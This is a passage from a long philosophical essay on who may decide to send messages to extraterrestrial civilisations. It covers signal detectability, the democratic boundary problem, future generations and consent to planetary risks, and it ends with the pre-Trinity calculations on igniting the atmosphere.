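Later that month Michael Garrett, who led the revision, was still saying that others should decide whether a reply is in the planet's interest. An astronomer should "just do your astronomy job", he told Central Florida Public Media's *What comes next?* (2026). He also wondered how to make sure that any reply represented the whole planet rather than a few of its cultures.

### The case for talking first

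The Academy's rules do not cover first messages, so people who oppose sending them have had to rely on persuasion. The best-known attempt is the February 2015 statement, released shortly before a scientific meeting in California at which both sides spoke. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* reports the statement's argument that a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion should come first, because nobody can know whether an alien civilisation would be benign or hostile and a message could affect everyone on Earth. The science fiction writer David Brin, who signed the statement, complained that his opponents had caricatured people like him as afraid of invading monsters. He thought that a public debate might attract an audience of half a billion and would be good for SETI. John Gertz, another critic of METI, argued in 2016 that the time had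 come to regulate both first messages and replies.

Brin's audience figure looks very optimistic, but the argument depends only on the claims that the outcome is uncertain and that the stakes are very large. Bill Diamond, the president of the SETI Institute, disputes the first claim. He told Central Florida Public Media that a civilisation able to pick up our signal would have had to survive the dangers of its own technology, and so had probably become benevolent. This inference is weak because a species could learn to cooperate at home and still treat outsiders badly, as plenty of human societies have done. Stephen Hawking drew the opposite conclusion from what happened to Native Americans after Columbus arrived, but one planet's history is not much evidence either. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought it as unscientific to assume that aliens are wise as to assume that they have murderous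 impulses, and that seems right.

Uncertainty about the consequences is a reason to wait when waiting does little harm. It would not by itself justify a ban, since people do many things with unknown consequences. Michaud pointed out that, given the distances, there is no real urgency in sending a reply, and the same is true of a first message. A single exchange with Luyten's Star would take about 25 years, so a few years of discussion beforehand would add little to the delay.

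Some objections do not depend on the aliens being hostile. Chelsea Haramia, a philosopher at Bonn University, includes misrepresenting humanity and acting without people's consent among the moral risks of sending a message. Michaud cares less about who gets to speak than about whether we survive. A friendly reply would therefore answer Michaud's worry, but the sender could still have misrepresented humanity or acted without people's consent.

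### Is it too late to hide?

Seth Shostak thinks that our broadcasts have already revealed Earth's presence. He conceded in 2015 that our own SETI equipment could not detect Earth's stray signals from 100 light years away, because they would be between 100 and one million times too weak. But he estimated that our receivers become about 100 times more sensitive each century. At that rate, a civilisation one to three centuries ahead of us could detect our broadcasts, and any that could threaten us from another star would presumably be much further ahead.

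Brin replied that the leakage is far too weak for even an advanced civilisation to detect. Benford and Billingham think detecting it would take an antenna roughly the size of Wales. We could not realistically build one, though a species thousands of years ahead of us perhaps could.

Whatever the answer, a leaked broadcast and a beamed message are not equally detectable. The power that arrives at each square metre of a distant receiver is

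S = PG / 4πd²

where P is the transmitter's power and d is the distance. G is the antenna's gain, which means how many times stronger the signal is in the chosen direction than it would be if the same power spread out evenly. A television mast has a low gain and a large dish has an enormous one. For a given power and receiver, the distance at which someone can detect the signal grows with the square root of the gain. A gain of one million therefore makes the signal detectable a thousand times further away. A sender can also put all the power into a narrow band of frequencies and repeat the message, which makes it easier to pick out from noise.

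The same formula converts Shostak's figures into distances. A signal that is 100 times too weak to detect at 100 light years would be just detectable at 10 light years. One that is a million times too weak at that distance would be detectable only within a tenth of a light year, and the nearest star is about four light years away. Listeners with equipment like ours would therefore miss almost everything we leak, but they might well notice a powerful beam aimed at them. Listeners with receivers a million times better could have found us already, and for them a message might add little.

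This causes problems for both sides. The 2015 statement refers to civilisations "millions of years more advanced than us", and The Space Review observes that such civilisations ought to be able to hear our leakage. The critics' argument depends on a civilisation that is advanced enough to harm us but has not noticed us. One could exist, because a civilisation with a good receiver might not point it at the right star or recognise what it picks up. But this danger is narrower than the statement suggests.

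The supporters have a worse problem, which is that there is little point in sending a deliberate message if it is no more noticeable than old television. Douglas Vakoch, who later led the group behind the Tromsø message, said in 2015 that our searches can find only intentional signals stronger than our own leakage, and that this would remain true for two or three centuries. That is a sensible reason to transmit to listeners at our level, but it also implies that a message could reveal Earth to someone who would otherwise have missed it. Vakoch could reply that the message is meant to invite aliens who already know about us and may be waiting for a sign that we want to talk. It would still change what they do, and the rest of humanity would have to live with the result.

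Radar is better evidence than television that it is too late to hide. Astronomers have long bounced powerful, narrow beams off planets and asteroids, and whatever misses the target carries on into space. Anyone in the path of such a beam could detect it about as easily as a message. Vakoch suggested adding messages to the radar work at Arecibo. But a radar beam crosses a given star only by chance, and usually briefly, while someone sending a message picks a promising star and can keep aiming at it.

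### Permission and silence

Shostak also dismissed international consultation because he did not know "what the decision metric is". The Space Review adds that people rarely reach worldwide consensus, and questions whether a consensus on this would represent such a divided species. These are fair objections to the 2015 statement's demand for a worldwide consensus. If people can never reach one, the demand amounts to a permanent ban, and those who make it should defend it as one.

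Disagreement about whether to transmit does not entitle anyone to transmit without permission, just as neighbours who cannot agree about felling a shared tree do not each gain the right to fell it. Consultation also need not require unanimity. The 1995 draft would have let the General Assembly decide, and someone who objects to that body can still think that some broader body should be asked before a handful of enthusiasts act.

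It is harder to dismiss the argument that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will ever hear anything. Contact might bring great benefits, including knowledge far beyond ours, and a policy of silence gives up that chance on behalf of everyone, including people who would gladly take the risk. Zaitsev argued for transmitting and also sent messages himself, and if they ever bring a useful answer, those who urged caution will have been wrong.

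But humanity can still send a message after a period of silence, whereas it cannot recall one already sent. That justifies silence for now, provided that the question stays open. The justification would be much weaker if the consultation never finished or never began, because whoever kept the subject off the agenda would then have decided for everyone else. The record since 1995 suggests that this is a real possibility. Shostak also worries that trying to reduce Earth's radio leakage would "hamstring every future generation". That would be a serious harm, but the 2015 statement was about intentional signals, and banning those would not require switching off any radars.

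### Might it be better if nobody speaks for Earth?

An essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, rejects both camps. Its writer thinks that supporters of METI rely on either the kindness of aliens or the protection of distance, and finds both assumptions dubious. The writer also rejects Brin's wish to consult "humanity's best and wisest sages", because no authority exists that could bring such a discussion to a legitimate and enforceable conclusion. Given how many global institutions work, the writer considers this "almost certainly just as well" and is glad that nobody yet speaks for Earth.

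A permanent spokesman for humanity could suppress disagreement on Earth while presenting a false unity to extraterrestrials, and a powerful government might take control of the post. But even without a spokesman, people with access to a radio dish have already transmitted in Earth's name. If it is good that nobody speaks for Earth, that seems to be a reason to stop such transmissions. A body could have the power to refuse permission without the power to compose or send messages, so the fear of a world spokesman does not count against it in the same way.

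Bilder considers what such a body might require in law and decides against a treaty for now. He argues that contact is a remote prospect, that the UN has more urgent work, and that a treaty few states ratified could weaken the existing principles. He would prefer a non-binding General Assembly resolution, which could endorse those principles, set up some international monitoring and give countries a basis for their own laws. This proposal is modest and probably achievable, but his confidence in the current rules is less convincing. He expects responsible researchers to follow them, but those who transmit disagree with their critics about what responsibility requires, and the Academy has never managed to adopt a rule for first messages. He also thinks the issue mainly concerns the few countries and scientists engaged in SETI, although he accepts that the consequences could reach all nations.

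National laws would at least apply to the people who own the equipment. The planetary scientist David Grinspoon, quoted by Centauri Dreams, observed in 2007 that most transmitters powerful enough for METI belonged to governments or to large organisations that answer to public opinion. A few countries could therefore regulate much of METI by requiring their observatories to ask permission before sending a message. But Grinspoon expected powerful technology to spread to small groups and individuals with no oversight, until someone "in every neighborhood" might be able to transmit on humanity's behalf.

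## Who counts as affected: living people, future people and others

Before people could vote on whether to send a message to another star, someone would have to decide who could vote. A preliminary vote would not settle this, because it would need a list of voters too. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and they call the people entitled to a say in a decision the *demos*.

*The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012) describes two early responses to the problem. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that each people could define itself however it liked. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that the American South was undemocratic to the extent that it excluded Black people, whatever white Southerners thought. Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory could not solve the problem, because a group has to exist before it can decide anything by voting.

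As Whelan points out, a vote cannot choose its own first voters. But Song argues that the reasons people want votes, such as treating one another as equals, can also help us decide whom to include.

People usually overlook the problem of who belongs to the demos, because state borders determine which elections they vote in and few of them ask why. Borders are less useful for deciding who should have had a say in the message that METI International sent from Tromsø in 2017. The demos might have been the organisation's members, the citizens of Norway, the citizens of the United States (where the organisation is based), or everyone on Earth.

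### Everyone affected

According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The idea goes back to a maxim in the sixth-century Code of Justinian that what touches all must be approved by all. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that the principle is appealing because people without a say are at the mercy of forces they can barely control.

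The principle needs some limits. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, counts only important interests, so a council that closes a street for the weekend doesn't owe a vote to everyone who must walk a few hundred metres further. She also excludes decisions that nobody should settle by voting. The philosopher Robert Nozick's example is a rejected suitor, who may care enormously whom his beloved marries but has no right to vote on it. Someone with a transmitter might claim that sending a greeting is a personal freedom of the same kind. That would be a good argument if the greeting carried no risk for anyone else, but the two sides of the METI debate disagree about whether it does.

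A harder problem is what "affected" means. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) distinguishes the people a decision actually affects from those it might possibly affect. Giving a vote only to those actually affected is circular, as Song explains in her account of Goodin's argument, because we can't tell whom a decision affects until we know what it is, and that depends on who makes it. For example, if only a dozen astronomers vote on a transmission and decide to stay silent, nobody else seems to be affected and the electorate looks about right, but if they decide to transmit, they may affect billions of people and the same electorate looks far too small.

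We could try to escape the circle by comparing the options. Valentini points out that keeping an old tax system affects everyone who would have done better or worse under the alternative. Similarly, staying silent affects anyone who would have gained from contact. This is fairer to supporters of METI, but it assumes that someone has already chosen the options, and that choice also determines who gets a vote.

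Goodin includes everyone who might be affected by any outcome of "any possible question that might possibly appear on any possible ballot". Since almost any question might appear on a ballot, almost everyone in the world would have a vote on everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that it defeats the principle's original purpose of finding the right boundaries for democratic units.

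That is a serious objection if we want to know who should vote on a village bypass, but it matters much less for planetary decisions, whose effects may by definition reach everyone. If we accept that exposing people to a serious risk affects them, we can include everyone in planetary decisions without giving Peruvians a vote on the bypass. A bare possibility of harm should not be enough, because that standard would have required the Soviet engineers who bounced Morse code off Venus in 1962 to get the world's permission to test their radar.

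### Everyone subjected

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the *all-subjected principle*, under which only people bound by a decision's rules or coercion are owed a say. Its defenders argue that a law backed by threats overrides your will, so you should have a part in making it. Valentini distinguishes people who have a legal duty to obey from people whom a state actually coerces. The difference matters to a refugee because a state could refuse to recognise her as a legal subject and still use force against her.

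This principle sounds narrower, but the political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks it also leads to a world demos. A state's border controls threaten force against foreigners as well as citizens, so in his view the state owes both groups a democratic justification for those controls. *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) criticises the usual view's assumption that a self-ruling people with definite limits exists before politics begins.

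David Miller, who ties democracy to national communities, replies that a border guard only prevents you from doing one thing, whereas coercion forces you to do something in particular. Valentini doubts that this distinction can determine which policies need democratic justification, because tax laws also prevent people from keeping their whole income and nobody thinks they are exempt. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, adds that states also claim the right to prosecute foreigners for terrorism, piracy and counterfeiting the state's currency, even when they act abroad, so a state's laws already bind people who will never visit it.

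However the argument about borders is resolved, the all-subjected principle gives odd results for METI. A law against transmitting orders people to do something and threatens them with punishment, while a transmission does neither. If only coercion gives people a claim to a say, the handful of people who want to transmit are entitled to help decide on a ban, but the billions they might endanger have no claim to help decide on the transmission. Similarly, in Valentini's example, a nuclear power station near a border coerces none of the neighbours, but it could matter far more to their lives than a law requiring them to wear seat belts. The all-affected principle seems the better guide for acts that affect people physically rather than through law.

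### States, stakes and votes

Song rejects both principles as the main basis for deciding who belongs to a demos, and argues that the demos should normally follow the borders of the state. Political equality requires equal rights and a real opportunity to use them, and states are the main institutions that secure these. People who share a political life are also more willing to listen to one another and pay for each other's welfare. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, which is at least consistent with her worry that people lose interest in voting as the electorate grows.

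The all-affected principle also has a problem with stability. Every decision affects a different set of people, so each would require a new demos. Representatives wouldn't know whom they represented, and most of the argument would be about who could vote. Planetary decisions partly avoid this because the demos would always be everyone, but people would still argue about which decisions were planetary. For example, Seth Shostak, who thinks our broadcasts have already revealed Earth, could say that one more message into space affects nobody and needs no world vote.

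If the demos were strictly bounded by the state, about five million Norwegians, fewer than one in a thousand of the world's people, could decide on the Tromsø message for everyone. Song doesn't have to accept that, because she allows the other principles to supplement state boundaries. She also describes Miller's suggestion that outsiders could send representatives to address a legislature before it acts. A hearing would be better than nothing, but Norwegians would still make the final decision because the antenna is in their country.

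Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision. For example, four regions with equal populations might vote on a plan to cool the climate. Three would each gain one unit of welfare, and the fourth would lose five because its rains would fail. With equal votes, the plan passes by three to one. If each region's vote counts in proportion to what it stands to gain or lose, the plan fails by five to three. When there are two options and people vote for their own interests, weighting votes this way always selects the option with the larger total benefit.

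Warren argues in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* that people's claims to inclusion should be proportional to their essential interests in governing and developing their own lives. On this view, a fisherman whose island is disappearing would have a stronger claim than an investor with far more money at risk.

One difficulty with weighting by stakes is that someone has to measure them. Valentini replies that people can agree about some stakes, and that it would be unreasonable to deny that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate policy than the British do. Weighting works much less well for METI, because people who expect friendly aliens and people who expect hostile ones disagree about whether the stakes are gains or losses, and surveying the population can't settle that disagreement.

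Votes on messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) may not need to be weighted. The philosopher Thomas Christiano opposes equal votes on global decisions because they affect people so unequally. But if the main danger of METI is that a hostile civilisation destroys ours, the worst outcome is much the same in Dhaka and Oslo. Equal votes are easiest to defend for decisions that threaten everyone most. Solar geoengineering is different, because some countries could gain rain while others lost it.

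### Is there a world demos?

Hatfield and Trueblood raise the worry that a referendum on messages to extraterrestrials would lack democratic credentials without a global demos. They refer to Valentini, who finds that the slogan "No global demos, no global democracy" conflates two meanings of "demos". The word can mean the people who ought to be included in a decision, or a group with enough trust and common ground to govern itself democratically. Humanity might be a demos in the first sense without being one in the second.

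One of the four arguments she finds in the slogan is that global democracy would be undesirable because no decision applies to everybody. She rejects this argument under either principle of inclusion, citing climate change, trade and border controls.

The only objection she accepts is that global democracy would not work now. She imagines a democratic world body for managing the climate, which rules that the United States must take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. The United States would almost certainly refuse.

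Others claim that global democracy could never work, because people cannot feel solidarity with the whole world, agree on basic principles or keep up with global politics. Valentini replies that an unemployed Spaniard may already feel closer to an unemployed American than to a Spanish banker, that India and Canada manage democracy despite deep differences, and that parties could simplify world politics for voters as they do national politics. These replies show that the claim is unproven, but they give less reason to expect a world democracy soon, since India and Canada had states, courts and armies to hold them together.

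The last argument is that forming a global demos would do too much harm. People have often become a demos by uniting against a tyrant, so humanity might first need a world tyranny. Valentini answers that shared dangers such as nuclear weapons could bring people together instead. Song worries more about the resulting world state, which she thinks could become a tool for its strongest member. That member might then relabel its wars as police actions.

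A vote on one message would demand much less of people than a world government would, since nobody would have to take in refugees or pay foreign taxes. If the world voted to transmit, the losers could not stop it, but a vote for silence would work only if everyone with a powerful enough transmitter complied, and Valentini's doubts about the United States would apply to them too. The lack of trust is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that a world vote could restrain anyone, and it does not strengthen a small group's claim to decide for everyone.

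### Two messages, two electorates

The people affected by a message also depend on how far it travels. The earliest a reply can arrive is

year of reply = year of sending + 2 × distance in light years

The Tromsø message was sent to a target about 12 light years away, so a reply could arrive as early as about 2042. A reply from the Arecibo message's target could not arrive for some 50,000 years.

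Most people who were alive in 2017 can expect to be alive in 2042, so they have an obvious claim to belong to the first demos. The very old are a harder case, because a woman who was 90 in 2017 will almost certainly never hear a reply. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the principle can exclude people as well as include them. I think it would be wrong to take away her vote, because she may care a great deal about what happens to her grandchildren. But if concern for others counts as being affected, the principle excludes almost nobody.

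Children have the most years at stake but no vote. At roughly 130 million births a year, more than three billion people will be born between the transmission and the earliest reply. They will make up about a third of the people alive to receive it, and nobody could have consulted them before the transmission.

A reply would also reach us before any other consequence. If the message reached a hostile civilisation in 2030 and it sent ships at a tenth of the speed of light, they would arrive around 2150. People alive today might therefore benefit from the conversation and leave the danger to their descendants. A vote among the living would do little to protect those descendants, even if every adult on Earth took part.

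A reply from the Arecibo message's target will not affect anyone who was alive when the message was sent in 1974. Unless someone closer intercepts the beam, everyone with a stake in the answer will live about 2,000 generations later. Applied literally, the all-affected principle would therefore restrict the decision to people who had not been born and could not vote. People alive in 1974 had some claim to a say about the message's content, because they had an interest in how it portrayed them. They had a much weaker claim to decide on its risks, because they would bear none of them.

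### Representing future people

People's interests can be taken seriously without giving them a vote. Valentini came to doubt that any single principle can settle who should decide, and her later chapter *Who Should Decide?* (2024) separates that question from how the deciders should decide. Candidates for a university post have more at stake in the choice than anyone else, yet they are entitled to fair treatment from the hiring committee, not a seat on it.

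Her other example is her exclusion from the Brexit referendum. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she felt more wronged by this than by having no vote in that year's American presidential election, though she thought the American result affected her more. She suggests this was because Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, and because it seemed to be changing the terms on which they had come.

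Weighing people's interests on their behalf helps with those who cannot vote, but it could also excuse leaving out people who can. Any group of enthusiasts can claim to have weighed everyone's interests before transmitting. Living adults can correct mistakes about what they want, which is a good reason to ask them. Others will have to consider the interests of future people, who cannot correct such mistakes.

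One argument, based on a familiar puzzle in philosophy, denies that future people have any claim. Large decisions change who meets whom and when people have children, and therefore who is born. The victims of an attack in 2150 might never have existed if nobody had sent the message, so it is hard to say that the message made them worse off.

I doubt this puzzle, though real, removes future people's claim. People killed in 2150 would have important interests that depended on a decision taken in 2017. That seems enough for the decision to affect them, even if a different decision would have led to different people being born.

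Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, treats those who cannot take part as a separate boundary problem and mentions that proxies could represent them. A proxy might be a guardian of their interests, such as Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, who since 2016 has advised public bodies and reviewed their decisions but cannot overrule them. A stronger proposal is to reserve seats in a parliament for members who speak only for future people. Living voters could elect these members, or environmental groups could choose them, on the theory that such groups already share future people's interest in a habitable planet.

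If humanity survives at its present size for even a few thousand more years, future people will greatly outnumber the living. Giving their proxies seats in proportion to their numbers would give those proxies permanent control, but with only a token number of seats, the living could outvote them every time. It might be more sensible to let the proxies delay irreversible decisions, with no extra say over ordinary ones.

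The deeper objection is that those whom these proxies represent cannot authorise them or hold them to account. Future people cannot appoint a proxy, and the proxy will be dead by the time they can complain. Only the living can appoint and dismiss the proxy, so the proxy may serve the living instead. The living can also end the office. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the office lapse a few years later.

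I think this objection succeeds against any proxy who claims to accept a risk on future people's behalf, but it is weaker against one who only opposes a risk. Even without their instructions, we know that people in 2150 would rather not be attacked or starve, but we have no idea whether they would accept some danger in exchange for alien science. A guardian could therefore reasonably ask the living to leave a choice open, but could not give up that choice on behalf of later generations.

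In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The declaration commits governments to take account of the interests and needs of future people, but it is not legally binding and gives no one a vote or veto on their behalf. Governments can cite it when they argue about a planetary decision, though any accountability they have is still to living people.

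### Animals and the recipients

Animals also have interests, at least in avoiding pain and staying alive, and a planetary decision can affect all of them. An asteroid impact would threaten both people and most other large animals, so a proxy for animals would add little to a debate about preventing one. Cooling the climate could set animals' interests against ours, for instance if a change in rainfall helped farmers but dried out a wetland.

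A proxy for animals can observe what helps or harms them, which nobody can do with people who don't exist yet. But animals can't read the record later and condemn what others did in their name, as future people may. Independent supervision is therefore more important for an animals' proxy, because its mistakes will be found only if other people look for them.

A message sent into space would also affect anyone who receives it. News of another civilisation might enrich their lives, upset their religions or start a quarrel over who should answer, which would be their own version of the boundary problem. If the all-affected principle covers anyone with important interests, it is hard to see why it should cover only humans.

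We cannot ask the inhabitants of another planet whether they want to hear from us without contacting them. Listening first would help a little, since a deliberate signal from their planet would be some evidence that they welcome contact. But the signal might come from a small group acting against the wishes of everyone else there. Before making contact, a sender can at most consider the recipients' interests, and it knows almost nothing about what those are.

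### Whose humanity?

So far the largest proposed demos of living people has been "humanity", as if it were one group. Indigenous and postcolonial scholars have good reasons to distrust the word. European empires often claimed to act for mankind or civilisation while denying most of the people they ruled any say, and treating some of them as less than fully human. When a few wealthy countries now speak of humanity's future, they can again present their own plans as everyone's.

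A working group of Indigenous studies scholars raised this history with Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search for alien signals, in a statement connected with a 2018 workshop. They questioned how researchers talk about contact, intelligence and advanced civilisations, because colonisers had used similar language to rank peoples and justify taking their land. The criticism applies to people who only listen for signals as well as to those who send them. Someone who assumes that an "advanced" society has the right to lead any encounter will probably assume the same about societies on Earth.

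One reply is that a shared danger doesn't depend on a shared identity. A transmission reveals the location of everyone on the planet, whether or not they think of themselves as one people, and we need some word for all of them. The complaint about empires also relies on a broad idea of humanity, because excluding colonised peoples was wrong on the grounds that they had as good a claim to be included as anyone else.

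This is a good defence of the word, but it doesn't answer the complaint about power, and even a world vote might not. Indigenous peoples make up about 6 per cent of the world's population, so a majority of humanity could outvote them on every planetary decision, including those that put their land at particular risk. Weighting votes by stake would help where people agreed that the stakes were unequal, but someone would have to measure the stakes, and in the past the powerful usually did the measuring.

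## Consent to risks that no one can opt out of

A majority can outvote a minority, so giving everyone a vote does not protect everyone. Consent offers more protection, because a person whose consent is needed can refuse. Critics of planetary acts often rely on an argument of this form:

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk on people without their consent.
2. A planetary act imposes a serious risk on everyone.
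3. Not everyone has consented to it.
4. Therefore the act is wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody has obtained everyone's consent to anything. Anyone defending a planetary act therefore has to show that its risk isn't serious, that some serious risks need no consent, or that a looser kind of consent is enough.

### The comparison with medicine

In the programme for a workshop on messaging aliens (METI International, 2017), Kelly Smith summarises his argument that only "something like the informed consent of humanity" could justify sending a message. He grants that the risk may be extremely small, but it isn't zero, and the worst outcome is the end of all life on Earth. Scientists can study how likely that is, but they cannot determine from their data how large a chance of annihilation is reasonable. Doctors may not decide alone which risks their patients should take,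 and Smith thinks scientists have no better right to decide for humanity.

Plato argued that just as a sick man goes to a doctor, people should leave government to those who are able to govern. Modern medicine, however, gives a single non-expert, the patient, a veto, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. But a patient who refuses an operation mostly affects herself, while a person who vetoes a transmission also stops everyone who wanted to send it. The comparison with medicine is therefore a good reason not to leave the decision to astronomers, but a weaker reason to give every person on Earth a veto.

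Smith seems to accept this. In his chapter *METI or REGRETTI* (2020) he argues that the central ethical question is whether the people exposed to a risk agree to it, whatever its size. His remedy is much more modest than a world vote. He wants specialists in public policy, the social sciences and the humanities to help write explicit best practices, which would then become "soft law", meaning rules without legal force. He doesn't oppose messaging, and told KUST Review that he would personally love to push the transmit button. But even good guidelines written by scholars don't amount to consent from the people at risk. Smith admits that nobody could meet his requirement perfectly, and without a standard for how close is close enough, a sender could claim to have met it after a few workshops.

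*Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) defends messaging extraterrestrials but accepts that individuals may decide the course of history for everyone, even if the risk is slight. It recommends charitable guidelines, arguing that nobody can prevent unauthorised transmissions and that senders will ignore rules they find unreasonable. This is sensible advice about compliance, but the rules enthusiasts will follow may differ greatly from those the rest of humanity would choose.

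### Must a risk be known to be serious?

Alan Penny, an astronomer at the University of St Andrews and a vice president of METI International, doubts that fear of aliens is a reason not to send them messages. He argues in the workshop programme that a message might lead them to help us avoid destroying ourselves, or persuade them not to destroy us. Since we can't estimate the chance of either a good or a bad response, he thinks we have no rational grounds for choosing between sending and not sending.

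In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018), Jacob Haqq-Misra, a research scientist at the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science, argues that we can't know whether messaging aliens does more good than harm unless we discover them. A moratorium on messaging until the risk is better understood might therefore never end. He calls this approach "precautionary malevolence" because it assumes that contact would on balance be bad.

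These arguments are better replies to people who are sure that messaging is dangerous than to people who want to be asked. If someone proposed adding an untested drug to a town's water supply and said it was as likely to help as to harm, the residents would still expect a say. People can also give informed consent to unknown risks, as patients do when they join an early drug trial after a doctor tells them that nobody knows the odds.

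Penny's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that listening for aliens could be dangerous too, yet opponents of messaging do not want to ban it. Haqq-Misra suggested on Science Friday's *How To Talk With Aliens* (2018) that a society might collapse after receiving and interpreting information from a more advanced one. If every unknown danger needs universal consent, listening seems to need it as well. But people who detect a signal can still decide whether to decode it and what to do next, while people who transmit one have nothing left to decide. Senders also cannot escape the argument by saying that Earth is already detectable, because a single message could be the one that gets us noticed, as Haramia points out in *Intentional astrobiological signaling and questions of causal impotence* (2024).

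### Four kinds of consent

*Actual consent* means that a person knows what is proposed, is free to refuse, and agrees. Surgeons ask for it before operating. Nobody could get it from every adult on Earth, let alone from infants and people not yet born.

*Tacit consent* means agreeing through conduct rather than words. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. David Hume replied that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. Hume's objection is even stronger for decisions that bind the whole planet, because people have nowhere else to go. Silence can still be a kind of consent when people know about a proposal, can easily object, and have reason to think that objecting would work.

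*Hypothetical consent* is the agreement people would give if asked under suitable conditions. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a more ambitious version, in which the philosophers John Rawls and John Harsanyi imagined people choosing a social order without knowing what position they would have in it. Rawls thought these people would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the order with the highest average welfare.

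The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same plan. Suppose four regions have equal populations and a welfare of 10 each, and a plan to cool the climate would raise three of them to 13 and lower the fourth to 9. Harsanyi's people would accept the plan because the average would rise from 10 to 12. Rawls's people would reject it because the worst position would fall from 10 to 9. Anyone who claims that humanity "would agree" to a risk therefore has to explain why people would use one rule rather than the other.

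*Delegated consent* means that someone you have authorised agrees for you, as a government does when it signs a treaty. It is probably the only kind of consent that billions of people could give in practice. But many people live under governments they did not choose. Even citizens who chose their government have rarely, if ever, authorised it to accept a chance of extinction, and they cannot give that authorisation on behalf of other countries.

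### The objection from driving

If imposing a serious risk required the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, almost nobody could do anything. Sven Ove Hansson observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, since each driver slightly increases the chance of killing her. Her neighbours could forbid her to heat her house with coal, and airlines would need permission from everyone under their flight paths. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Under the same rule, one person's objection could stop humanity from deflecting an asteroid.

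This defeats the premise that imposing a risk always requires everyone's actual consent. Exempting risks below some probability might save the premise, but Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could justify such a threshold, because the same theory treats stealing even a penny as a violation. The threshold would also have to depend on how bad the harm is. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person is tiny, but with about eight billion people alive, the same chance of killing everyone equals 8,000 expected deaths.

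Small risks also accumulate. If each act carries an independent probability *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster after *n* acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each act carried a risk of one in a million, 100,000 such acts would carry a total risk of about 9.5 per cent. Allowing them all could therefore be plainly reckless even if each one fell below the threshold.

A different approach is to permit any risk whose total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms. Hansson objects that this ignores who gets the benefits and who suffers the harms. He imagines a factory gas leak that only one repairman can fix, and he would have a 90 per cent chance of dying. The managers could instead release the gas, exposing each of 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman causes 0.9 expected deaths, while releasing the gas causes 10. Hansson thinks a rational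 person might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to make one man bear so much of the risk.

He also points out that averages are less useful for unique catastrophes. A government that minimises expected road deaths will almost certainly save lives over many years, because good and bad luck even out across thousands of accidents. Luck can't even out this way with a single nuclear war. Expected deaths are still worth estimating in such cases, but we can't judge from them alone whether a gamble that could end everything is acceptable.

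In his own proposal, Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, then asks what could override it. Drivers endanger one another, but each also benefits from being allowed to drive. People can exchange different risks too. You might live near a factory whose products someone else uses, while she lives near one whose products you use. Hansson would allow a risk if it is part of an equitable social system that works to the exposed person's advantage. Without the requirement of equity, this rule would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off for it.

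Driving could pass this test, since even people who never drive use ambulances and eat food that arrives by lorry. A message to the stars does much worse. The sender can offer everyone else the same freedom to transmit, but people who fear a reply have no use for it, and using it would only add to the danger. The sender might also promise to share any knowledge the aliens send, which would be a real benefit, but nobody knows whether any will come. And nobody could compensate the victims if the message led to extinction.

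Majority voting can also be seen as an exchange in which people accept defeat on some questions because they expect to win on others and can try again later. The 49 per cent who lose a vote may have consented to deciding by vote, but they have not consented to the result. The exchange is much less attractive when one decision could prevent any further votes, or when the same people always lose. A majority can therefore be a good reason to go ahead, but it does not replace the consent of those who lost.

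The driving objection succeeds against a universal veto, but it doesn't justify every act that a veto would have prevented. People in a fair system of shared risks have accepted, or at least received, something in return, while people who have a planetary risk imposed on them for someone else's purposes may have received nothing.

### What the physicists calculated before Trinity

On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, physicists working on the bomb had worried that it might set off nuclear reactions in the air that would spread around the world. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the physicists Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer decided to keep working on the bomb, because Germany might build one first, and to try to calculate the risk in the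 meantime.

The danger came from nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. If nitrogen nuclei are hot enough, they can fuse and release energy. For the reaction to spread, they would have to produce energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Emil Konopinski and Edward Teller compared the two rates, and later published the calculation in a report with Cloyd Marvin. They used a ratio that they called the safety factor:

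safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. The report found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone expected. It fell as low as about 1.6, but only at temperatures that none of the bombs then planned could produce. Even a much larger bomb would lose additional energy in ways the basic calculation had left out. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's conclusion that no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions was likely. The report also recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates the report to April 1946, nine months after the test, though the physicists had done the essential calculations before the test.

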